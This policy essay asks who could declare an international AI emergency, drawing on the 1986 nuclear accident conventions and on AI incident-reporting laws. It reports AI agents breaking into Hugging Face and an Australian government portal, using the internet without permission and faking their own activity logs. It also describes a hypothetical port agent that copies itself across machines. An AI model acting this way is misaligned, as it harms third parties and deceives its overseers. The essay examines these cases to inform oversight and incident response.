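# Who could declare an international AI emergency

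## What an emergency declaration does and who governs AI now

An international emergency declaration is a formal finding, by a person or body with the authority to make it, that an event calls for an exceptional response from more than one country. The best-known example is the "public health emergency of international concern", which the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can declare when a disease threatens to spread across borders. No person or body has equivalent authority over artificial intelligence. If an AI system began to cause severe harm in several countries, presidents, company directors and UN officials could call it an emergency, but that would not oblige other governments to agree or act.

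No treaty defines an international AI emergency. A reasonable working definition is an event, caused or worsened by AI, that threatens severe harm across borders and exceeds one state's capacity to respond. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes several events that might qualify. Cascading AI failures could freeze financial markets, or the main AI providers could fail simultaneously, causing banks and hospitals to fail too. The paper also considers loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system.

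### Six steps

"Declaring an emergency" can refer to at least six separate government acts, from recognizing a problem to sending in troops. Different people may perform each one. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, manages container traffic for forty ports around the world. A faulty update causes it to copy itself onto other machines and misroute cargo, including medicine.

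1. Detecting the event. On Monday morning technicians in Rotterdam see that the agent has opened accounts on machines it has no business using.
2. Notifying others, which means telling other states or an international body what has happened without yet deciding whether it is an emergency. The Dutch government sends the technicians' findings to every country with an affected port.
3. Deciding that the event is an emergency. This is the declaration proper. On Tuesday an authorised body compares reports from eleven countries with a threshold that states agreed on beforehand, and finds that the event meets it.
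4. Activating a response, that is, starting one that people have prepared. Cloud companies suspend the agent's accounts, and a standby team of engineers begins deleting the copies.
5. Using exceptional powers, which governments lack in ordinary times. Two data-centre owners refuse to disconnect their machines, and ministers order them to do so under emergency laws.
6. Ending the emergency. Nine days later the same body finds that the event no longer meets the threshold. The ministers' orders lapse and ordinary law applies again.

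These steps can happen in a different order. Cloud companies would probably suspend the accounts on Monday, a day before anyone declared an emergency, and a good system would let them. Each step also requires something different. Detection requires access to AI systems, which companies mostly have and governments mostly lack. Notification requires a contact list and a duty to use it. Deciding requires someone who can judge poor evidence and whose judgement other governments will accept. Exceptional powers require a law. A mistaken declaration could also do more harm than a mistaken notification, because it could close working ports, while the notification would waste a few hours of some officials' time.

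### What a declaration can do

A declaration is only a statement, so it works only if people have some reason to respond to it. Its most basic effect is to draw attention. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, lists "creating common knowledge of an emergency" among the functions of an emergency institution. Common knowledge means that every government knows about the emergency and knows that the others know. This matters when a government could lose out by acting alone. The Dutch government might hesitate to take Rotterdam's system offline if it expected Antwerp, across the border, to keep running and take the ships. A public finding gives each government some reason to expect the other to act.

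A declaration brings money and staff only if someone has arranged for them in advance. A contingency fund's rules can make payment conditional on a declaration, and agencies can promise to lend specialists once one is made. Legal powers work in much the same way. A legislature can grant ministers a power in advance that they can use only when a stated trigger occurs (a pre-delegated power), and an international declaration can be that trigger.

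A declaration can also make unpopular decisions easier for politicians to defend, because a minister who orders a costly shutdown can point to a finding by outsiders. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that more measures count as legitimate when leaders frame an incident as a collective international crisis. The mechanism is plausible and these cases offer some support for it, but three cases are too few to establish a rule.

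The same cases give reason not to expect too much from a declaration. WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, but Wilkinson and colleagues describe the global response as improvised, because WHO had no means of enforcement and governments put national interests first. In the WannaCry attack, technical experts dealt with much of the problem through contacts they already had, without any world body declaring an emergency.

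### Binding decisions, recommendations and consent

The UN Security Council can issue binding decisions. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, the UN's founding treaty, members agree to carry them out, so a state that ignores one breaks international law. WHO's Director-General can only make recommendations, and declaring a health emergency lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel. States may lawfully ignore these, though doing so may hurt their reputations.

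Both kinds of authority rest on consent, because the world has no legislature and a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Security Council can bind Norway because Norway ratified the Charter. An advisory body also needs consent, because states must give it the job, pay for it, send it reports and agree to give its findings more weight than any other opinion. Agreeing to a procedure in advance makes a quick decision possible, because states have already accepted that they may have to live with an outcome they dislike. Without that agreement, they must negotiate while the harm spreads.

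US consent, the most important for AI, looks hard to get. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump, speaking to the UN General Assembly in September, rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. However, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among the developments of the same diplomatic season. The American position may therefore leave room for a shared alarm that doesn't control anything, though not for an authority that gives orders.

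### Who governs AI in late 2026

AI is now governed by something close to a regime complex, a collection of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicted such an arrangement. National efforts have multiplied, but coordination between them remains limited and uneven, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026).

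Most binding rules on AI are in national and state laws. China has binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. In the United States, two of the most relevant statutes are state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to maintain safety frameworks and set penalties for non-compliance. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) objects that such laws suit continuing oversight and provide no mechanism for a crisis. This slightly understates California's law, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But reporting an incident does not declare an emergency, and a California office cannot declare one for other states or countries. National governments can declare emergencies under their general emergency laws, but only for their own countries.

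The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a cross-border authority because it covers 27 countries. Under its rules for general-purpose models, a panel of independent experts can alert the European Commission, the EU's executive, to a systemic risk, and the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An alert concerns only the EU market, and governments elsewhere have no duty to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many countries that might have copied the EU's rules have chosen other approaches or moved away from binding regulation.

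Companies would often be the first to know of an AI emergency, because they run the systems and hold most of the information about failures. They can also switch off their own models faster than a government could order it. On 9 November 2026, nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the leaders of nine countries signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. The developers among them committed to mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control". Company policy can go no further, since OpenAI cannot stop a Google model and no developer can recall a model whose files thousands of people have already downloaded. A company also has commercial reasons to keep a failure quiet, so it is a poor judge of when the rest of the world should hear about it.

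Several governments also run an AI security institute (sometimes called a safety institute), a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and have run joint tests. Their agreements with developers give them access that other institutions lack, so governments would probably turn to them for advice in a crisis. But their work is research and evaluation. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving them formal crisis-response mandates, which suggests that they don't have them now.

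The UN has two new AI bodies. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and Guterres announced in New Delhi in February 2026 that it had its 40 experts (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). Its job is to give national policymakers evidence, according to the technology news site The Stack. The Panel examined the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, but it published its account in September, as analysis and not as a warning. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for discussion. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, and its next conference is due in May 2027, so it meets too rarely to warn of an emergency.

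In Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). This was a request to governments, made shortly before he was due to leave office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes his departure as a critical moment for AI governance. The Security Council, which discussed the risks of advanced AI in September, has no specific mandate to declare an AI crisis, though it might stretch its general powers over threats to peace to cover one.

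Recent appeals by heads of government confirm the gap. In September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could, among other things, convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Calling such a meeting would not amount to finding that an emergency exists. Neither the United States nor China is a listed signatory. The signatories of the Paris Declaration were more cautious. They endorsed rapid alert systems but agreed only that it was worth exploring whether a wider cooperation mechanism would help.

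### One narrow power in a dispersed system

Dispersed governance has advantages. The Carnegie working paper argues that separate institutions can choose their members to suit the issue and make progress without waiting for a treaty. The UN AI Advisory Body's 2023 interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, likewise favoured governance that was "agile, networked, flexible". Differences between routine rules are usually tolerable. If one country requires a label on AI-generated video and its neighbour does not, companies complain but continue to operate.

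A fast crisis that crosses borders is harder to handle this way. In the port example, if Rotterdam deletes its copies of the agent on Tuesday but the Brazilian port of Santos waits until Friday, the agent may be back in Rotterdam by Thursday. Contradictory announcements would leave port operators unsure whose instructions to follow. The Carnegie paper itself lists the lack of a "high-level conductor" as one drawback of a regime complex.

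This problem is the basis of the case for a central emergency power. That power can be quite limited, with one body or procedure determining that an emergency has begun and all other authority staying dispersed. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, summarises an op-ed in which the legal scholar Jon Truby calls for a single authorised channel for communication and containment. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, go further and argue for an international AI agency.

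How much a single international declaration would help depends on the crisis. It adds little if one company can end the danger by switching off one model. *International AI Institutions* raises the opposite worry, that coordinated countermeasures might come far too slowly to stop a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The declaration also has to come from someone the important governments will heed. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that responses fragment or stall when governments contest the authority behind them. A declarer whom Washington or Beijing rejected might only add to the confusion.

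The main doubt, though, is that emergency powers may grow. Officials who gain powers by declaring an emergency have a reason to declare one, and less reason to declare it over. A threshold such as "severe harm" gives them wide discretion. The powers to demand a company's internal data or order a model offline would also be useful in ordinary times, so agencies will look for reasons to keep them. Existing proposals vary greatly in scope. *International AI Institutions* describes one by Gutierrez for an organisation that could issue "red notice" alerts, which developers could contest before an arbitration board. It also describes one by Turchin and others for a UN-backed control agency that they call "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI".

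One response is to divide the six steps among different institutions. An international body would only make the finding, while national governments would keep the exceptional powers under their own laws and courts. The body would then gain little by exaggerating, but governments could more easily ignore it. They could fix that only by attaching consequences to its finding, such as money or automatic legal powers. The more consequences they attached, the more it would matter who controlled the finding, so the original worry would return.

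## Notifying other states: the 1986 nuclear accident conventions

Governments worry less about notifying other states of an accident than about emergency declarations, because a state that reports an accident doesn't give anyone authority over itself. Some of the clearest treaty law on notification covers nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states adopted one convention on warning each other and another on asking for help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body in Vienna, passes on the warnings and requests. Neither convention gives the IAEA, or anyone else, the power to declare an emergency.

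### From explosion to admission

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday 26 April. An alarm went off at an army headquarters at 3:12, according to a chronology by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. At about the same time, informants told the Soviet energy minister of an accident, which they described as a small defect. The government understood more once senior officials had flown to the site, but it warned no other country.

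The contaminated air reached Sweden on Sunday, and radiation began to rise at some of the country's 25 permanent monitoring stations. Staff did not start collecting the stations' data systematically until Monday, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986).

People noticed when an employee's shoes set off a detector at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm at about 7:30 on Monday morning, Swedish time, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. Managers suspected their own reactors and sent about 800 people away. They also prepared to shut down a reactor, according to a log of the day published by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear power. Managers at Studsvik, a research centre 200 kilometres along the coast, thought one of their own laboratories was leaking.

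The radiation institute heard from Forsmark at around 10:00. At 12:15 Sweden's defence research institute learned of the supposed leak and analysed an air sample it had just taken in Stockholm. The proportions of radioactive isotopes showed that a reactor had failed, and researchers used weather data to trace the air back over the western Soviet Union. By about 13:00 they had ruled out every Swedish reactor and had five candidate sites, including Chernobyl. They used a network Sweden had built to check compliance with bans on nuclear tests.

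A Swedish diplomat in Moscow reported telephoning three Soviet agencies, all of which said they had no explanation (Schmemann, *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, New York Times). The Politburo, the Soviet leadership, met the same day, and nobody in the minutes proposed warning Sweden (National Security Archive, *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo*, 1986). Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, and Anatoly Dobrynin pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko suggested giving special information to "our friends", because they bought Soviet nuclear equipment.

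At 9 p.m. Moscow time, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a four-sentence statement. It acknowledged a damaged reactor but did not mention radiation or other countries. The next morning the Politburo heard that the situation was "catastrophic", according to notes taken by one of its members, Vorotnikov (*April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*).

Prompt notice on Saturday would have given Sweden about a day to prepare before the cloud arrived and spared Forsmark an evacuation. Before the Soviet statement, Sweden's energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, complained that whoever was responsible had ignored international agreements on warnings. But the IAEA had only issued guidelines on reporting such releases, and no general treaty required states to follow them.

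### What a state must report

The IAEA's governing board called for draft treaties on 21 May. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, and the IAEA's members adopted both texts on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification treaty took effect on 27 October, partly because only three states had to accept it first. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

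Article 1 of the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets four conditions that an accident must meet before the duty to notify applies. The accident must involve facilities or activities of a party to the convention, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must have crossed a border or be capable of crossing one, and it must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The facilities and activities covered include any reactor "wherever located", waste sites, transport and the radioactive power sources of satellites.

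When these conditions hold, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country the release may physically affect, giving the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows about the cause, the make-up of the release, the weather, its own monitoring results and the protective measures it has taken or planned. It must send updates until the emergency is over. The state may send the information in confidence, in which case the IAEA may not circulate it freely.

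Article 1 does not set a radiation level above which a release is significant, or say who decides whether it is. In practice the state where the accident happens decides, since it has the information and the duty to report. Italy's expert objected to this in the final session, according to the minutes in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Italy had proposed compulsory reporting of every significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. Its expert argued that the duty should last until it was clear that other states were safe.

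Disagreement over whether to mention nuclear weapons nearly prevented agreement on the text. Until the day before the session ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of them, even an implicit one. The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside the compulsory list. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States indicated that they would report weapons accidents with effects abroad, but as a matter of policy rather than a legal obligation. France's expert added that a state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its security.

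The convention sets no penalty for a state that fails to notify others. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins. Uzbekistan did so in 2025, according to the entry *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

### Asking for help

Soviet officials had to improvise in 1986, asking experts in West Germany and Sweden how to put out a burning reactor, UPI (1986) reported. The second treaty, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), sets rules for such requests. Any party that needs help may ask for it, even if the accident began in another country. Each state it approaches must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but may refuse. States also tell the IAEA in advance which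 experts and equipment they could lend.

The state that requests help directs it, although the helpers' own supervisor keeps immediate charge of them and their equipment. Helpers may work for free. Otherwise the requesting state pays their costs, but under the treaty helpers must consider the needs of developing countries before deciding whether to charge. Unless it has opted out, the requesting state also gives foreign personnel immunity from arrest and lawsuits over their work, and takes on claims from third parties. Without such rules, officials might have to negotiate liability during an accident.

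### The IAEA as a switchboard

The IAEA's main job under the two treaties is to connect governments. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list and a contact point of its own. When a notification arrives, the IAEA must immediately inform its members, the other parties, any other state that the release may affect and relevant international organisations. It gives further details on request. It also forwards requests for help, offers what resources it has, and coordinates the response if the requesting state wants it to. The national contact authorities meet every two years, and one meeting drew 268 people from 113 countries, according to the IAEA.

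The treaties give the IAEA no right to inspect a suspected accident site or to overrule a state that denies having an accident. The IAEA can still tell the public what has been reported and measured, as it did when a rumour of another Soviet accident spread in February 1988. It announced that it had received no reports of an accident and that no one had measured a significant change in Europe's radioactivity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Jittery at Rumors of Soviet Nuclear Accident*. The measurements mattered because a lack of reports was weak evidence that nothing had happened. The IAEA could have truthfully said that nobody had reported anything on the morning of 28 April 1986, two days after the Chernobyl explosion.

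### The INES severity scale

Governments rate the severity of nuclear events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Each of its seven levels is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The criteria cover harm to people and the environment, damage to a plant's radiation barriers, and failures of safety systems that came close to causing an accident.

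| Level | Name | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Waste tank explosion at Mayak, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Damaged fuel at Paks, Hungary, 2003 |
| 2 | Incident | Partial loss of backup power at Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
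| 1 | Anomaly | Minor fault in a safety component |

The country where the event happens assigns the INES level, and the IAEA circulates it. Ratings are often provisional and can change as evidence comes in. INES was designed to explain events to the public. Unlike in a graded alert system, no response follows automatically from a level, so a Level 6 rating does not release money or oblige a neighbouring country to do anything.

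### Fukushima: prompt notice, late understanding

Japan met the basic duty to notify, which the Soviet Union had failed to meet. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japanese regulators informed the IAEA the same day. Details came more slowly, and within days the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for faster and fuller information, then flew to Tokyo to press for it.

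Japan's rating also lagged behind the accident. Regulators provisionally assigned Level 4 on 12 March and Level 5 on 18 March. They moved to Level 7 only on 12 April, weeks after most of the release into the air, so anyone who waited for that rating before acting would have waited a month. Their estimates of the release were 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels of iodine equivalent (a measure of radioactivity), far above the several tens of thousands at which Level 7 starts. I see no need to assume a cover-up, because the tsunami had knocked out instruments and the regulators had at first rated each reactor separately.

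Other governments didn't wait to make their own assessments. France's nuclear regulator publicly judged the accident a Level 6 on 15 March, and the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away when Japan's evacuation zone had a radius of 20 kilometres. Later that year the IAEA's members asked it to analyse emergencies and their likely course, as well as relay the accident state's reports. This widened its role considerably, but its analysis still depends largely on information from the accident state.

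### Ruthenium-106: a cloud without an owner

In the autumn of 2017, laboratories across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope found in spent nuclear fuel. They found almost no other radioactive isotopes with it, which made a reactor accident unlikely. The IAEA asked its members for information, and none reported an event that could explain the cloud. In November, France's radiation safety institute calculated that the source probably lay between the Volga and the Urals and had released 100 to 300 terabecquerels. Russia's weather service confirmed high readings near Mayak, a fuel reprocessing complex in the southern Urals. The Russian nuclear company Rosatom denied an accident there, and no state has accepted responsibility since.

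Scientists found the probable region, as they had in 1986, but this time no admission followed. A brief release inside a closed industrial site is much easier to keep denying than a burning reactor surrounded by evacuated towns, and outside measurements could not prove which building the release came from.

It isn't clear that anyone broke the notification treaty. Concentrations in the rest of Europe were too low to threaten health, so the responsible state could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for its neighbours. Italy's 1986 objection fits this case well. Article 1 left the judgement to the state that knew most about the release and had the most to lose by reporting it.

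### Nuclear sites under attack

The drafters in 1986 had accidents in mind, and their treaty fits some cases from the war in Ukraine badly. Russia has controlled the Zaporizhzhia plant, which is on Ukrainian territory, since March 2022. Article 1 covers facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control", so after a release there, each country could say the other should report it. The treaty also applies only if a release has occurred or is likely. In November 2026 the plant lost all outside power for more than 12 hours and ran its safety systems on diesel generators, according to Cook (2026), in *"Nuclear safety" warning as strikes cause Chernobyl power reductions*. Other states needed to know about that, whether or not it met the treaty's threshold.

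The IAEA has filled much of this gap by sending its own staff to nuclear sites. It had sent more than 200 missions to Ukraine by September 2025 and was present at all the nuclear sites, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025). When a drone hit a spent fuel store near Chernobyl in June 2026, Ukraine informed the IAEA, whose experts confirmed that radiation was normal and found serious damage to a building (Xinhua's *IAEA chief urges stop to attack facility with nuclear material* (2026)). This arrangement is much stronger than a relay because the IAEA can check what a government tells it.

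The IAEA still needs permission to visit a damaged nuclear site. After strikes on the Zaporizhzhia site in Ukraine in October 2026, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had to ask for prompt access to the places hit, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ предупредило об опасности ударов по ядерным объектам после атак на ЗАЭС* (2026). Grossi also told the agency's board that a drone strike on 17 May had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates and made backup generation necessary (IAEA, 2026).

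### What carries over to AI

The administrative parts of the nuclear system would transfer to AI fairly easily. Governments could name contact points staffed around the clock, list engineers they would lend, and agree on who directs and pays them. In the port example, Dutch officials could bring in specialists from Singapore and keep control of the work in Rotterdam. Liability rules might matter even more for AI than for reactors, because a visiting engineer who deletes the wrong software could shut down a working port.

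The main difference between nuclear and AI accidents is how easily other states can detect them. Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident without Soviet cooperation because radioactive material reached Swedish territory, and its isotopes showed what kind of facility it had come from. A dangerous failure inside an AI company's data centre may leave no trace outside it. If a model deceives its developers during testing, for instance, the developers may be the only people able to report it.

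Outsiders can observe some AI failures. Anyone can test a model whose files are public, and a company can find an intruding agent on its own servers. Tracing the agent to its source is harder, since thousands of customers may use the same model and some may have altered it. I therefore expect many AI incidents to resemble the ruthenium case, with visible effects, a plausible suspect and no admission. Sweden's test-ban network was useful in 1986 because it already existed. Governments could likewise make AI incidents easier to trace by arranging outside sources of evidence beforehand, such as records from cloud providers and access for AI security institutes.

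A treaty between states would also miss incidents that governments don't know about. The Soviet government ran Chernobyl, but private companies run most advanced AI systems, so governments would first need reporting laws like California's. Notification would probably be voluntary for military AI, as it is for nuclear weapons. For everything else, Italy's rejected rule looks like a better model than Article 1. It would require a state to notify others unless it could show that they were safe. That would produce more false alarms, but these do little harm, and a copy of a runaway agent can cross a border much faster than a radioactive cloud.

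## Who must be told of a serious AI incident

Before one government can warn another about an AI incident, it will usually need a report from a company. Someone at the company has to recognise that the event is serious and report it to a public authority, which then has to decide whether to contact governments abroad. Several recent laws require companies to report some incidents, but the process can still fail at any of these steps.

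### Duties and deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets deadlines for these reports. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares Chinese, European and American rules.

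In the United States, the duties to report come from state laws. California's SB 53 sets one deadline for incidents that put lives in immediate danger and a much longer one for the rest. New York's RAISE Act sets a single 72-hour deadline. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office |
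| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | European AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable public authority |
| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Serious network incidents, with or without AI | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator | Government regulators |

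China's deadlines are the shortest, but they come from general cybersecurity rules. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidance on AI emergencies that sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidance advises companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs and to prepare a response in advance. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and less with catastrophes. The main regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public, so it may not apply to a model that a company is still testing privately.

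A short deadline helps only if the company knows it has something to report. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database. A company that overlooks an incident for two months can therefore still report it on time.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The agents reached dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

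OpenAI missed several chances to find out earlier. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were communicating and using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company opened a security investigation on 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service. The people leading the investigation did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and testing soon resumed.

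The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face stopped them and announced the attack on 16 July, without identifying whose agents they were. OpenAI received a security alert about its own network on 19 July and traced the activity to its agents. On 20 July it connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face, and it publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

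A week later, OpenAI added that its agents had used accounts on four other online services during the attack, and that it was notifying the service owners directly. In its public statements in July and August, OpenAI mentioned contacts with Hugging Face, other affected companies and outside investigators, but not with any government. Combs (2026) reported on 23 July, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI had declined to comment. Foreign governments may well have learned of the incident from the news.

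OpenAI went public within about a day of connecting the parts of the problem, inside the five days that the EU Code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. Most of the delay came earlier, when people inside the company had seen those parts but had not connected them. OpenAI has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

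Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the delay was avoidable. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. But the organisations could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident, Mission Local reports.

### Why California did not require a report

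At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law arguably didn't apply. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, and three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, but nobody was hurt in the attack.

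The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met but doubted the third, because the attack had caused little financial damage and was far from causing mass injury.

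Later in August, after Snow had spoken, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI. The law would still require proof of a greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether an incident meets such conditions until someone has investigated it, and that reports are supposed to give officials that information in the first place.

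The Office of Emergency Services replied that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable concern, since officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may overlook an important one. But a definition that excludes an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company is too narrow. Arnold and Llerena would extend the definition to unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody has been harmed. To limit the burden, they suggest letting companies send a brief notice first and the details after they have dealt with the problem. The 1986 nuclear convention works similarly.

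In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that California must make sure its government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute, partly because it can hurt the companies that do it. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). The lawsuit is about the safeguards, not the disclosure, but other companies might still conclude that keeping quiet is safer. To reduce this fear,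 the EU Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A legal duty would probably do more, because hiding an incident would then be risky too.

### How Australia found out

OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government system, and the company took much longer to tell anyone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through documents released by the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

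OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security flaw. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the official who coordinates the national response to cyberattacks heard about the incident only nine days after the email arrived.

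About 92 days passed between the breach and the prime minister's office learning of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify and record the breach, then another 29 to send the email. The last nine passed inside the Australian government. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days before the email. If Australia had copied the EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, and the five days had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August. Finding the breach sooner would have required better monitoring at OpenAI. The nine days in Canberra were mostly an administrative failure, and a round-the-clock contact point, like those in the nuclear system, could have shortened that delay.

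Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September that OpenAI had hacked an Australian government agency. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, argues that the delay in disclosure was more serious than the hack, because it showed that OpenAI was still not identifying and disclosing such incidents properly. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 2 October it disclosed that it had hacked another agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

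The released documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A private company decided when a foreign government would learn that someone had broken into its systems, and could also have decided when the public found out.

### From one government to another

None of the rules in the table requires a government to notify another country's government. The EU comes closest. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the EU once they have signed confidentiality agreements. But the article does not require them to share it, so the Commission could receive a report and tell nobody abroad.

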